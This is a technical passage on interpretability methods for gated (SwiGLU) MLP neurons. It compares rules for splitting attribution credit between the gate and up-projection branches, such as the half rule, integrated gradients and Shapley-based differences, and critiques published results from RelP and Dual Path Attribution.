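### Replacing the block with a transcoder

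Transcoders avoid splitting credit between the gate and the up-projection by replacing the gated block. A transcoder is a separate network trained to produce the MLP's output from the MLP's input, with only a few of its many units, called features, active on any token. In the usual design, each feature has one input vector and one output vector, like a neuron in a plain MLP, so credit for an active feature can pass back through that single input vector. Circuit tracing, which maps how features in earlier layers affect those in later ones, can use transcoders for this reason.

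The credit then describes the transcoder and applies to the original model only as far as the two compute the same thing in the same way. Hong and colleagues list the resources needed for training, the work of labelling features, and reconstruction errors as limits on such methods. They also say that linking features to input tokens often requires building and pruning elaborate graphs, which is resource-intensive in large models.

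We also cannot use a transcoder to determine which branch filters. A transcoder that reproduced the block perfectly would output almost nothing for the neuron in both state B and state C, and its features would not have to reflect the difference between the two states. To find out which branch was responsible, we have to examine z_g and z_u in the original block.

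## Sharing the credit between gate and up-projection

Up-only credit gives nothing to an attention head that opens a gate. Crediting both branches fixes this, but measuring them one at a time counts the score about twice, because the whole score depends on each factor of the product. The rules below remove the surplus in different ways. The table applies them to state A, where z_g = 2, z_u = 3, λ = 0.5 and the score is 2.64.

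| Rule | Gate branch | Up branch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 3.27 | 2.64 | 5.91 |
| Gradient times input, sigmoid held fixed | 2.64 | 2.64 | 5.28 |
| Half rule | 1.32 | 1.32 | 2.64 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 1.47 | 1.17 | 2.64 |
| Proportional to size | 0.98 | 1.66 | 2.64 |

### Counting a product twice

Gradient times input needs the slope of the score with respect to each branch. For the up branch, the slope is λ × g, or 0.88, and multiplying it by z_u gives 2.64. For the gate branch, it is λ × z_u × SiLU′(z_g). The slope of SiLU at 2 is

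SiLU′(2) = 0.881 + 2 × 0.881 × 0.119 = 1.09

so the gate's credit is 0.5 × 3 × 1.09 × 2, or 3.27.

The total is 3.27 too high, and most of the surplus comes from the multiplication. Raising either factor by 1% raises the product by 1%, so each factor gets credit for the whole 2.64. The remaining 0.63 comes from the sigmoid inside SiLU, which also rises with z_g. *MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) derives both errors for Mamba, a type of model that carries a running memory from token to token instead of using attention. Mamba's blocks multiply the memory's output by a SiLU gate. The paper calls the error from this multiplication a "spurious doubling" of relevance.

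The doubling compounds with depth, so a path through three gated blocks counts eight times as much as it should compared with one that stays in the residual stream. The sigmoid error can also reverse the sign of the total. In state B, gradient times input assigns 0.32 to the gate and −0.11 to the up branch, for a total of 0.21, although the neuron's score is −0.11.

### The half rule

*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) extends LRP to the operations inside transformers. When N factors are multiplied, its rule, which the paper derives in two ways, gives each factor 1/N of the relevance, so the two branches of a gated neuron get half each. Arras and colleagues had already tested this split on LSTMs, where it did badly.

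One derivation expands the product around its actual values. In state A, the first-order terms for g and z_u are 2.64 each, and a constant of −2.64 brings the sum back to the score. Splitting the constant equally leaves 1.32 for each branch, but the expansion does not require an equal split. Assigning the whole constant to the gate would leave the gate with 0 and the up branch with 2.64, which is the signal-take-all rule.

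The other derivation uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. It averages what each player adds over every order in which the players could join. If an absent factor counts as zero, the first factor to join adds nothing and the second adds the whole 2.64. Each factor joins second in one of the two orders, so each gets 1.32.

The equal split depends on the choice to count the gate branch as one factor. If the activation is written as sigmoid(z_g) × z_g × z_u, it has three factors that would get 0.88 each, and the gate branch, which supplies two of them, would get 1.76. AttnLRP avoids this by treating SiLU as one step and applying the identity rule, which passes all the relevance of an activation function's output back to its input. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) gives the same rule for element-wise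 activation functions.

In code, the half rule takes two small changes to the gradient computation. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues write them, in the notation used here, as

- SiLU(z_g) = z_g × [sigmoid(z_g)]
- a = 0.5 × (g × z_u) + 0.5 × [g × z_u]

where square brackets mark a value that the gradient treats as constant. The output stays the same, but the gradient through the product is half as large. Multiplying this modified gradient by the input gives each branch its 1.32. Both changes are necessary. With the second alone, the gate would get 1.64 and the up branch 1.32, and the total of 2.96 would still be too high.

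Freezing one factor would also restore conservation, but Rezaei Jafari and colleagues prefer halving because it better preserves the gradient's direction. Freezing the gate removes every contribution through w_gate, whereas halving shrinks the contributions through both branches equally. The three components from the previous section illustrate the difference.

| Component | Branch it feeds | Credit with the gate frozen | Credit under the half rule | Fall in score on removal |
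|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention head | gate | 0 | 1.32 | 2.64 |
| Earlier neuron | up | 2.20 | 1.10 | 2.20 |
| Token embedding | up | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.44 |

The half rule gives every component half of its removal effect, so it ranks them correctly. The share is exactly half only because the head supplies all of z_g. If two heads each contributed 1 to z_g, removing one would lower the score by 1.55, and the half rule would give it 0.66, or 43% of that drop.

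### RelP on gated models

Activation patching needs a separate run for every component. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once by multiplying each component's change between the two inputs by the gradient of the output. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) introduces relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a coefficient from LRP and uses the half rule wherever a model has multiplicative gates.

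They tested it on 100 prompts in which one person gives something to another and the model has to name the recipient. Each prompt had a counterpart with the two names swapped. The table shows the correlation between each method's estimates and the results of activation patching in the three gated models.

| Model | Component | Attribution patching | RelP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B | residual stream | 0.684 | 0.922 |
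| | attention outputs | 0.933 | 0.965 |
| | MLP outputs | 0.717 | 0.981 |
| Qwen2-7B | residual stream | 0.230 | 0.549 |
| | attention outputs | 0.395 | 0.569 |
| | MLP outputs | 0.471 | 0.622 |
| Gemma2-2B | residual stream | 0.391 | 0.769 |
| | attention outputs | 0.942 | 0.956 |
| | MLP outputs | 0.910 | 0.952 |

RelP did better in all nine comparisons, but it is unclear how much the half rule contributed. RelP also freezes the normalization scale and the sigmoid-like factor in the activation function, and these changes helped a great deal in models without gates, raising the correlation for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large from 0.006 to 0.956. The experiment also never scored a gate and an up branch separately. An MLP's output lies downstream of its own gate, so the half rule affects its score only through the gated blocks in later layers.

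In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) developed RelP concurrently and applied it to single MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. They looked for the neurons that make a verb agree with its subject, as in "The parents are". About 200 neurons reproduced nearly all the model's preference for the right verb form, with the remaining neurons set to their averages. RelP found smaller sets of neurons than integrated gradients and needed one backward pass, compared with ten for their version of integrated gradients. They scored the product a, so this result also supports the method as a whole but doesn't test how it divides a neuron's credit.

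### Integrated gradients on one neuron

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced integrated gradients, which avoids double counting by adding up small changes along a path. For state A with a baseline of zero, the path is z_g = 2t and z_u = 3t, with t running from 0 to 1. At each point, the slope with respect to z_u is λ × SiLU(2t), so the up branch's credit is

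0.5 × 3 × (average of SiLU between 0 and 2) = 1.5 × 0.78 = 1.17

The gate's credit is the integral of λ × 3t × SiLU′(2t) × 2, which is 1.47. The gate and up-projection credits sum to 2.64, because the credits always add up to the difference between the actual score and the baseline score.

The gate gets more than half the credit because of SiLU's curve. The plain part of the neuron's score, 1.50, is symmetric in the two branches, so each gets 0.75. The tanh part, 1.14, is split into 0.72 for the gate and 0.42 for the up branch. For small z_g, this part grows like z_g² × z_u, and the squared factor gets two-thirds of the credit. With a ReLU gate and a positive z_g, the two branches would get equal shares.

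The split also depends on the path. When x grows in a straight line from zero, z_g and z_u grow steadily, but g follows the curve of SiLU. If g grew steadily from 0 to 1.76 instead, each branch would get 1.32, as under the half rule. *Robust Attribution Regularization* (2019) defines integrated gradients for a layer inside a network by following the curve that the layer's values trace as the input changes. A straight path in the token embeddings usually becomes a curved path in later blocks. The same neuron in the same final state can therefore have different splits, depending on how the earlier layers shape the path.

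Integrated gradients has one clear advantage over rules based on size, because rescaling w_up and w_down does not affect it. The function along the path stays the same. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan supported the method with axioms that a good attribution should satisfy, and originally claimed that no other method satisfied them. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note that others later found counterexamples to this claim, and give four sets of axioms that single out integrated gradients within a class of methods. But the axioms take the baseline as given, and the choice of baseline can matter more than the choice of rule. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan also say they did not address interactions between features, and a gated neuron's product is such an interaction.

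### Shares in proportion to size

The last row of the opening table divides credit by magnitude, giving the gate the share |g| / (|g| + |z_u|). Lu, Odry and colleagues (2023) used this rule in *GAMER-MRIL identifies Disability-Related Brain Changes in Multiple Sclerosis*, for a network that classifies patients from brain scans. Their gate is a sigmoid and their signal is a tanh, so neither can exceed 1 in magnitude. They argued against comparing the values before these functions are applied, because those values are unbounded and cannot properly reflect each branch's contribution.

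To test the rule, they inverted the scan values in the regions it marked as most relevant and measured how much worse the network became at identifying severe disability. Inverting the top 40% of relevant regions reduced performance more when their rule chose the regions than when signal-take-all did, in an otherwise identical setup. The study was small and used a different kind of network. The objection to unbounded values also applies directly to SwiGLU, where z_u has no limit in either direction and the shares depend on the arbitrary scale of w_up.

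The rule also fails on silent neurons, because it gives the smaller share of the score to the branch with the smaller value, which is the branch that silenced the neuron. In state B, where the gate silenced the neuron, |g| is 0.07 and |z_u| is 3, so the gate gets 2% of the score. In state C, the up branch silenced the neuron and gets 5%.

Other rules could use fixed but unequal weights, which can be tuned with removal tests. But no fixed weights can be right for both B and C, because a different branch silences the neuron in each.

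### Dividing a difference between two inputs

We can avoid this problem by dividing the change in the score between two inputs. Call the gate values on the two inputs g₀ and g₁ and the up values u₀ and u₁. The change in the product is g₁u₁ − g₀u₀. Adding and subtracting g₀u₁ gives

g₁u₁ − g₀u₀ = (g₁ − g₀) × u₁ + g₀ × (u₁ − u₀)

Here the up branch changes first, while the gate still has its old value, and the gate then changes with the up branch at its new value. Adding and subtracting g₁u₀ instead puts the gate first:

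g₁u₁ − g₀u₀ = (g₁ − g₀) × u₀ + g₁ × (u₁ − u₀)

Both equations are exact, so their average is too:

Δ(g × z_u) = Δg × mean(z_u) + mean(g) × Δz_u

Δ is the change from the first input to the second, and each mean is the average of the two inputs' values. Multiplying by λ turns the activation into the score. The first term is the gate's credit and the second is the up branch's. They add up exactly to the change in score, however far apart the inputs are.

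| Change | Gate's credit | Up branch's credit | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | −2.75 | 0 | −2.75 |
| A to C | 0 | −2.55 | −2.55 |
| B to C | +1.42 | −1.22 | +0.20 |

Only the gate changes from A to B, so it gets all the credit, as does the up branch from A to C, where it alone changes. Any reasonable method would give the same result for these two rows. From B to C, the gate opens and the up branch empties. These two large effects almost cancel, and neither is visible in the scores of −0.11 and 0.09.

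The credits are also the Shapley values for two players, each of which can switch from its value on the first input to its value on the second. For the change from B to C, the two possible orders are:

| Order of switching | Score after the first switch | Gate adds | Up branch adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate, then up branch | 2.64 | +2.75 | −2.55 |
| Up branch, then gate | −0.004 | +0.09 | +0.10 |
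| Average | | +1.42 | −1.22 |

If the gate opens first, the neuron passes through state A, where it writes strongly, before the change in the up branch brings its output back down. If the up branch drops to near zero first, opening the gate has little effect. The gate's effect is therefore 2.75 when it changes first and 0.09 when it changes second. The average is a fair compromise between the orders, but when both branches change, the separate effects are worth reporting too.

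When g₀ and u₀ are zero, the gate's term and the up branch's term both equal g₁ × u₁/2. The half rule is thus the special case in which the first input is replaced by zero.

Integrated gradients gives the same split as Shapley if g and z_u move in a straight line between the two states. If z_g and z_u move in a straight line instead, the credits for the change from B to C are +0.40 for the gate and −0.20 for the up branch. On that path, z_g is negative for two-thirds of the way, so z_u has mostly fallen before the gate opens. The Shapley split does not depend on a path, because it uses only the four combinations of the branches' end values, which researchers can measure in a real model by freezing one branch at a time.

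### Choosing the baseline

Under the exact identity, state A's credits change completely depending on the baseline, even though its score stays the same.

| Baseline for state A | Gate's credit | Up branch's credit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero in both branches | 1.32 | 1.32 | 2.64 |
| State B | 2.75 | 0 | 2.75 |
| State C | 0 | 2.55 | 2.55 |

The credits mean something different in each row. With B as the baseline, they explain why the neuron writes on this input but not on one where its gate is shut. With C, they explain why it writes more than on an input with an empty up branch. With the zero baseline, they show what the score depends on, and the two branches share the credit equally because the score depends on both. The half rule and gate-only credit therefore differ for state A only because they use different baselines.

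When Arora and colleagues have matched pairs of sentences, such as one with a singular subject and one with a plural subject, they use the other sentence in the pair as the baseline. On ordinary text, they use zero. Zero is always available, but it's an unusual state for a gated neuron. Without biases, both pre-activations are exactly zero only when x is perpendicular to both reading vectors, which almost never happens with real inputs.

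Averaging the two branches separately over many inputs can also create a state that never occurs, although an average seems a more natural reference. Suppose a neuron is in state B on half of the reference tokens and in state C on the other half. Its average gate value is 0.84 and its average z_u is 1.55, so setting the neuron to both averages would give a score of 0.65. The average score on the actual tokens is −0.01, because the gate is open only where z_u is close to zero.

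We can avoid this by splitting the score difference from each reference token separately, then averaging the credits. For state A, that gives the gate 1.38 and the up branch 1.28. The total of 2.65 is the difference between A's score and the neuron's actual average score. Comparing A directly with the averaged branches would give 1.04 and 0.94, leaving out 0.66 of the difference.

### Why suppression needs a contrast

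LRP divides up a neuron's relevance score, and a neuron that is shut off has almost none. Achtibat and colleagues note that an activation of zero receives no relevance from later layers under any of their rules. They consider this an advantage because it keeps the calculation stable, but it also means that the attributions don't show when a neuron has been successfully suppressed.

The table shows how the rules divide the score of −0.11 in state B.

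| Rule | Gate's credit | Up branch's credit |
|---|---|---|
| Signal-take-all | 0 | −0.11 |
| Half rule | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Proportional to size | −0.003 | −0.105 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 0.17 | −0.27 |
| Exact difference from state A | −2.75 | 0 |

Only the last row shows that the gate removed a large write. The first three rules give each branch between 0% and 100% of the score, so neither share can exceed 0.11 in magnitude. Integrated gradients can exceed this because its path passes through SiLU's dip, where the gate value reaches −0.28 before rising back towards zero. The gate's 0.17 comes from that rise and is unrelated to the 2.64 that an open gate would have let through.

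Dividing the same score differently would not solve the problem. A conserving rule could give the gate −2.75 and the up branch 2.64, which add up to −0.11. But 2.64 is the neuron's score with z_g at 2, and nothing in state B makes 2 the right value to compare against. The score would be 5.89 with z_g at 4 and zero with z_g at 0. The size of the suppression depends on which open gate we compare the shut one with, so a rule has to take that value from another input or assume it.

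A second input is not always enough, because the method also has to account for how the neuron behaves between the two states. Suppose A and B differ only in one attention head's output, which adds nothing to z_g in A and −6 in B. Swapping that output between the two inputs changes the score by 2.75 in either direction. The next table shows the results of attribution patching and RelP for this neuron. Both methods use the head's actual change but take the slope from only one input.

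| Input where the slope is measured | Actual change on swapping in the other input's value | Attribution patching | RelP |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, gate open | −2.75 | −9.82 | −3.96 |
| B, gate shut | +2.75 | −0.47 | +0.08 |

Starting from the shut state, RelP finds 3% of the head's effect, and attribution patching gets the sign wrong. SiLU is almost flat at −4 and slopes slightly downwards, so its local slope doesn't show that the neuron would write strongly if z_g rose by 6. Starting from the open state, both methods detect the suppression but overestimate it. This example is a single neuron with a large change, and errors may partly cancel across many neurons. Still, when using these methods to look for suppression, it is better to measure the slope on the input where the gate is open, and preferably on both inputs.

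The exact identity gives the gate a credit of −2.75 for the change from A to B. We can pass this credit further back by multiplying each component's change in z_g by the ratio Δg/Δz_g, here −1.83/−6, or about 0.31, and then by λ and the mean of z_u. The head gets 0.31 × (−6) × 0.5 × 3, which is the full −2.75 if the ratio is not rounded. Components that contributed the same amount on both inputs get no credit, even if the neuron could not have been active without them.

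The reference input should have an open gate and a similar z_u. If its gate is also shut, the gate's credit will be close to zero, even if the gate strongly suppresses the neuron on both inputs. If its z_u is near zero, as in C, the gate's credit for the change to B is −1.42 instead of −2.75, because the mean of z_u is only 1.55. If one word in a prompt seems to shut the gate, the natural reference is the same prompt with that word replaced, provided that a check of z_g and z_u shows that the gate opens and z_u stays about the same.

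## Testing a credit split by removing what it ranks highest

A neuron's score can be split between the gate and the up-projection in any proportion and still satisfy conservation, so choosing a split requires a test. We can rank the parts of a prompt or a model by the credit they get under each split, remove the highest-ranked parts, and see which ranking best predicts the damage. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) ran this test on a SwiGLU model in *Dual Path Attribution*. Their method, also called Layer-wise Target Propagation, has an adjustable weight that ranges from giving all the credit to the gate to giving it all to the up-projection.

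### Moving the target backwards

Jantsch and colleagues include the indirect effects that a direct score leaves out by moving the target direction t back through the model. At each layer, they add a vector to the target for every neuron and attention head, representing how that unit turned its input into score. The result is an effective target for every layer and token position. A component's credit is the dot product of its write with the effective target at the point where it writes, so scoring every component takes only one forward pass and one backward pass.

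For a gated neuron, λ is now the dot product of w_down with the effective target just after the block. Two paths lead back to the neuron's input:

- up path: λ × g × w_up
- gate path: λ × sigmoid(z_g) × z_u × w_gate

The up path holds the gate value fixed. The gate path holds z_u fixed and treats SiLU as multiplication by a constant, g/z_g, which equals the sigmoid factor. Both paths also include the fixed normalization scale. The gate formula in the paper's main text omits z_u, but the derivation in its appendix includes it, as conservation requires.

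Taking the dot product of either path with the block's input x gives the neuron's whole score, so adding the two paths would count it twice. The method therefore uses a weighted sum:

μ_up × up path + μ_gate × gate path, where μ_up + μ_gate = 1

Any such pair of weights conserves the neuron's score. Below, p stands for μ_up. Up-only credit corresponds to p = 1, the half rule to p = 0.5, and gate-only credit to p = 0. The table shows how p affects the three components that produce state A.

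| Component | p = 0 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | Fall in score on removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention head, feeds the gate | 2.64 | 2.38 | 1.32 | 0 | 2.64 |
| Earlier neuron, feeds the up branch | 0 | 0.22 | 1.10 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| Token embedding, feeds the up branch | 0 | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

The total credit is 2.64 for every value of p, but the ranking depends on p. The head ranks first if p is below about 0.55, and the earlier neuron ranks first if p is higher. Removing the head does more damage, so a removal test on this neuron would favour values of p below that threshold.

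As with RelP, the weight affects the credit of earlier components but not of the neuron whose credit it divides. The test therefore measures how well a split passes credit back through gated blocks. It does not score the gate and up branches separately.

An attention head has three paths, through its queries, its keys and its values (what it copies from the tokens it reads). The weights on these paths also add up to 1, but the approximation for the attention pattern does not conserve credit, so the total credit can change as the target passes through attention.

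### Disruption and recovery

Jantsch and colleagues measure faithfulness by the probability of the right answer after removing components, as a percentage of its value in the intact model. If removing the ten highest-ranked components lowers this probability from 0.60 to 0.15, the result is 25%. They repeat the measurement as they remove more of the top-ranked components, and the area under the resulting curve is the disruption score. A lower score is better because a good ranking starts with the components that the answer depends on.

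Recovery instead keeps only the highest-ranked items and measures how much of the original probability they produce, so a higher value is better. The total score is recovery minus disruption.

Recovery can exceed 100 because some components lower the probability of the right answer, and removing them may raise it above its value in the intact model. A ranking can therefore get a high score by putting these components last, as well as by putting useful ones first.

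### The sweep over weights

The table gives total scores for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The attention weights stayed at 0.25 for queries, 0.25 for keys and 0.5 for values. A blank cell means the published results don't include that value of p for that task.

| Weight of the up branch, p | Ranking components, indirect object identification | Ranking input tokens, IMDb reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 144.35 | 32.42 |
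| 0.1 | 153.37 | |
| 0.2 | 148.56 | 38.06 |
| 0.3 | 132.52 | |
| 0.4 | | 38.88 |
| 0.5 | 87.74 | 38.26 |
| 0.6 | | 36.93 |
| 0.7 | 56.83 | |
| 0.9 | | 29.56 |
| 1 | 45.04 | 26.15 |

In indirect object identification, as in the RelP tests, the model must name the recipient rather than the giver. The items to rank are all the attention heads and MLP neurons. In the IMDb task, the model judges whether a film review is positive or negative, and the items are the review's tokens. The task uses 1,000 reviews of 200 to 500 characters, half of them positive. The instructions around each review stay in place during the test.

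Up-only credit has the lowest score on both tasks. This reverses the LSTM results described earlier, in which signal-take-all did far better than the half rule. So those results don't justify up-only credit in SwiGLU models, at least for ranking components or tokens.

The best split differs between the two tasks. For IMDb tokens, all the tested weights from 0.2 to 0.6 score within two points of the best. For components, the half rule reaches only 57% of the best score, and even gate-only credit does much better.

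Jantsch and colleagues recommend p = 0.5 as a default and say it avoids sharp losses at the extremes of each sweep. For components, this holds at only one end, because the score at p = 0 is 57 points higher than at p = 0.5. They note that a lower p brings substantial gains here and suggest adapting the weights to the task.

The high component scores come from recovery. In the main comparison, the half rule already had a disruption score of 0.00 on this task, so there was almost no room to improve disruption. Disruption can't be negative, so recovery at p = 0.1 was at least 153. Much of the improvement may therefore reflect which components the ranking placed last.

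### Why the best weights may differ

Jantsch and colleagues propose that the importance of tokens depends more on content, which the up branch and attention values carry, and that the role of individual components depends more on control, which the gates, queries and keys provide. Their main experiments, on other tasks, showed a similar difference. Token rankings generally did best with p between 0.5 and 0.7, and component rankings with p near 0.2.

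Their attention sweep on indirect object identification doesn't fit this explanation well. With the MLP weights fixed at one half each, the balanced setting scored 87.74. Moving all of the attention weight to queries and keys lowered the score to 54.07, and moving it all to values lowered it to 29.14. So the benefit of a low p in the MLP is not part of a general preference for control paths.

Another possible reason is the number of blocks the credit crosses. A path's weight is the product of the weights at each gated block it crosses, while a write that goes straight to the output keeps its full weight.

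| Path from a component to the output | Weight at p = 0.1 | Weight at p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight through the residual stream | 1 | 1 |
| Through three gates | 0.73 | 0.13 |
| Through three up branches | 0.001 | 0.13 |
| Through two gates and two up branches | 0.008 | 0.06 |

The half rule gives little weight to a component that acts mainly by opening gates in several later layers. A low p corrects this but almost ignores paths that cross several up branches. A token embedding enters at the first layer and usually affects the output through long, mixed paths, which get the most weight when p is near one half. A middle value would therefore suit tokens, while a low value would suit components that act through gates. No published experiment has tested this explanation.

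The number of items may matter too. A review of this length has perhaps a hundred tokens, whereas Llama 3.1 8B has about 14,000 MLP neurons per layer. A recovery test that restores only a tiny fraction of the neurons depends heavily on the order at the top of the ranking, and a small change in p can alter that order.

The published table can't separate these explanations because its columns differ in both the task and the type of item ranked. Ranking tokens and components on the same prompts would show whether the type of item causes the difference.

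### A good weight does not identify the filter

Jantsch and colleagues say that the MLP sweep can measure "the extent to which the gating mechanism acts as a selective suppressor". But the gate path gives very little credit for suppression, as the silent neurons in states B and C show, so the high scores at low p are not evidence that gates suppress neurons.

In state B, the head that adds −6 to z_g again silences the neuron. In state C, a different head silences the neuron by adding −2.9 to z_u, which would otherwise be 3. The next table compares each head's actual effect with its credit.

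| Silent neuron | Actual effect of the head on the score | Credit at p = 0 | Credit at p = 0.5 | Credit at p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, shut by the gate | −2.75 | −0.16 | −0.08 | 0 |
| C, emptied by the up branch | −2.55 | 0 | −1.28 | −2.55 |

Up-only credit recovers the whole effect of the head that empties the up branch, but gate-only credit recovers only 6% of the effect of the head that shuts the gate. This is because the up path is multiplied by g, which is still 1.76 in state C, while the gate path is multiplied by the sigmoid factor, which is only 0.018 in state B.

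The gate path credits components for opening gates. In state A, it gives 2.64 to the head that makes the neuron active. The component results therefore support including gate-opening components in rankings more strongly than they support the claim that gates suppress unwanted writes. A model in which the up branches did most of the filtering could also score best at a low p, if a few attention heads held the important gates open.

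### Choosing neurons by gradients through either branch

An earlier study seems to favour the up branch. In *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*, Chen, Dejl and Toni (2025) looked for MLP neurons that help a model answer a particular question. They made each question multiple-choice, so that the answer was a single letter, and scored neurons with integrated gradients. They took the derivative of the right answer's probability with respect to z_u at 16 steps between zero and z_u's actual value.

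Chen and colleagues could have used the derivative with respect to the gate value g, but they chose the up branch because they found better neurons with it in their tests. An appendix chart shows the results of using the gate in Llama 2 7B.

By their published formula, however, the two versions should give every neuron the same score. When z_u is at half its value and g is unchanged, a is at half its value. The same is true when g is at half its value and z_u is unchanged. The two calculations are

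- up branch: z_u × average of (g × ∂P/∂a)
- gate branch: g × average of (z_u × ∂P/∂a)

where P is the probability of the right answer. In the first line, g is constant and can move outside the average, as z_u can in the second. Both lines then equal a × average of ∂P/∂a, taken over the same values of a. The difference between the two versions must therefore come from something in the computation that the formula doesn't show. One possibility is that the gate version changed only the derivative and still scaled z_u. Without an explanation for the gap, the comparison is weak evidence that the up branch deserves more credit.

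The up-branch version found neurons that affected the answers. Chen and colleagues reduced the scores of neurons that appeared for many questions, excluded common neurons that promote option letters or words such as "and", and kept about 12 to 17 neurons per question on average. They then doubled z_u in these neurons or set it to zero, and compared the effects on related and unrelated questions.

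| Questions | Edit to z_u | Change in the right answer's probability, related questions | Same, unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six school subjects | doubled | +77% | +18% |
| Six school subjects | set to zero | −28% | −5% |
| Facts in six languages | doubled | +249% | +7% |
| Facts in six languages | set to zero | −56% | +2% |

Their main measure is the ratio of the related change to the unrelated one, which is higher for neurons specific to a subject or language, whereas disruption doesn't require specificity. For the school subjects, ranking neurons by the integrated-gradients scores alone and setting the top ones to zero lowered the right answer's probability by 83% on related questions and 74% on unrelated ones. This version would score higher than the full method on disruption, but its ratio is only 1.1, compared with 5.6.

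The two studies don't contradict each other, because they test different things. Chen and colleagues ask which neurons to change, and the split inside a neuron doesn't matter for that, because doubling or zeroing z_u has the same effect as doubling or zeroing g. The sweep by Jantsch and colleagues passes a neuron's credit back to earlier components, and the split determines which of them get it.

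### How much weight the scores can bear

All the results from Jantsch and colleagues come from single runs, without error bars. Their main comparison gives a total of 86.87 for the half rule on indirect object identification in Llama 3.1 8B, while the sweep gives 87.74 for what should be the same setting. This suggests that differences of about a point mean little. The gap between p = 0.4 and p = 0.5 on IMDb is only 0.62, so the peak's location is uncertain. The 66-point gap between p = 0.1 and p = 0.5 for components is far too large to dismiss as noise, but it comes from one model and one set of sentence templates.

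With p fixed at 0.5, the same component test gives very different totals across models. The table compares the method with attribution patching, which uses ordinary gradients, and with a ranking of attention heads by the size of their activations.

| Model | Half rule in the MLP | Attribution patching | Attention heads by size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.87 | 84.39 | 92.92 |
| Llama 2 7B | 127.16 | 76.30 | 90.86 |
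| Mistral 7B | 172.15 | 104.50 | 94.37 |
| Qwen3 4B | 54.91 | 32.25 | 82.45 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 126.85 | 54.06 | 76.43 |
| GPT-2 Large, plain MLP | 112.31 | 142.03 | 75.28 |

The method beats attribution patching in all five gated models and loses to it in GPT-2 Large, which has no gates. We would expect this if much of the method's advantage came from not double counting products. The evidence is suggestive at best, since only one model lacks gates and the methods also treat attention differently. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B, the simple ranking by size still does better than the method. The Llama sweep does not establish the best weight for Qwen or Mistral.

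As in any ablation, the scores also depend on what replaces the removed components. Zeros are especially risky in a recovery test, which replaces all but a few neurons. Some components may then matter only because they compensate for the missing ones, and a weight that ranks them highly would score better. If replacing the zeros with averages or values from another prompt changed the best p, that p would reflect the test's design more than how the model works.

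Another problem is that the method attributes a logit, while disruption and recovery measure a probability. Jantsch and colleagues acknowledge that the method can miss components that help the right answer by lowering the logits of its rivals. Suppose the right answer has a logit of 2 and its only rival has a logit of 1, which gives the right answer a probability of 73%. A neuron that lowers the rival's logit to −1 raises that probability to 95%, but gets no credit because the right answer's logit is still 2. Depletion neurons in the last layers of gated models can work this way.

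The backward pass is also an approximation, because it holds one branch fixed while following the other and so leaves out the joint effect of changing both. Jantsch and colleagues warn that the method can fail where content and control interact strongly, and any product of two changing branches is an interaction of this kind.

### Running a sweep on another model

The weighted split needs only a small change to the code for the half rule. The line for SiLU stays the same, and the product becomes

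a = p × [g] × z_u + (1 − p) × g × [z_u]

where square brackets again mark constants. The output is the same for every p, and p = 0.5 gives the half rule. For a single neuron, the credits passed to the parts of x should add up to a × λ. If they don't, the code is probably missing a factor such as z_u in the gate path.

1. Choose prompts that the model answers correctly, and divide them into one set for choosing p and another for testing it. Choosing and testing on the same prompts would overstate the benefit.
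2. Set the target direction. If the task has an obvious rival answer, as indirect object identification does, use the difference between the two unembedding vectors. This gives credit to components that lower the rival's logit.
3. Run the backward pass for p from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, with the attention weights and normalization scales fixed. Use the same values for every task, so that the curves can be compared.
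4. Rank the items separately for each prompt and each p, then measure the right answer's probability after removing the top items and after keeping only those items. Include a random ranking. In Llama 3.1 8B, a random ranking of components scored 5.69 on indirect object identification.
5. Repeat the removals with at least one other replacement value. For neurons, set the product a to the replacement value, because changing one branch would also alter the comparison between them.
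6. Report disruption and recovery separately, with error bars from resampling the prompts.

The test also requires choosing which token positions to edit. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) describes setting chosen neurons in Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 to zero at every position except the first. The first position is an attention sink, meaning that many heads attend strongly to it regardless of what the token means. Editing it could damage the model for reasons unrelated to the ranking.

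The attribution adds little to the running time. On a set of reading-comprehension questions, Jantsch and colleagues needed 129 seconds to score the items in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 5,371 seconds for activation patching. The removal runs take up most of the time in a sweep, and their number grows with the number of weights, prompts and cut-off points.

Varying p in one group of layers at a time would be a useful extension. The published sweep uses the same weight in every layer, although conditional enrichment neurons dominate the early-middle layers and proportional change neurons are more common near the output. If the last layers had a different best weight, that would show that using a single p obscures differences within the model. Even then, finding which branch silenced a particular neuron would require changing one branch while holding the other fixed.

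## Freezing one branch at a time

We can find out which branch makes a neuron's output differ between two inputs by giving one branch the same value on both and measuring how much of the difference remains. The rest of the network runs normally. Freezing tests a branch's effect by changing the computation, whereas a credit rule only divides a score.

### The procedure

Researchers do this with code called a hook, which reads or replaces a value inside the network as it runs.

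1. Choose pairs of inputs that differ only in the property under study, such as a true and a false version of the same sentence. End both with the same token and measure there, so that the last word itself cannot account for the difference.
2. Run both inputs normally and record g and z_u for every neuron in the chosen layers at that token.
3. Put the recorded values back unchanged. The output should stay the same, and if it doesn't, the code is wrong. Du, Rossi and Hu (2026), in *RouteVerify*, use this check, which they call a self-patch.
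4. In both runs, replace g with the average of its two recorded values. Leave z_u free, let the later layers run, and measure the output.
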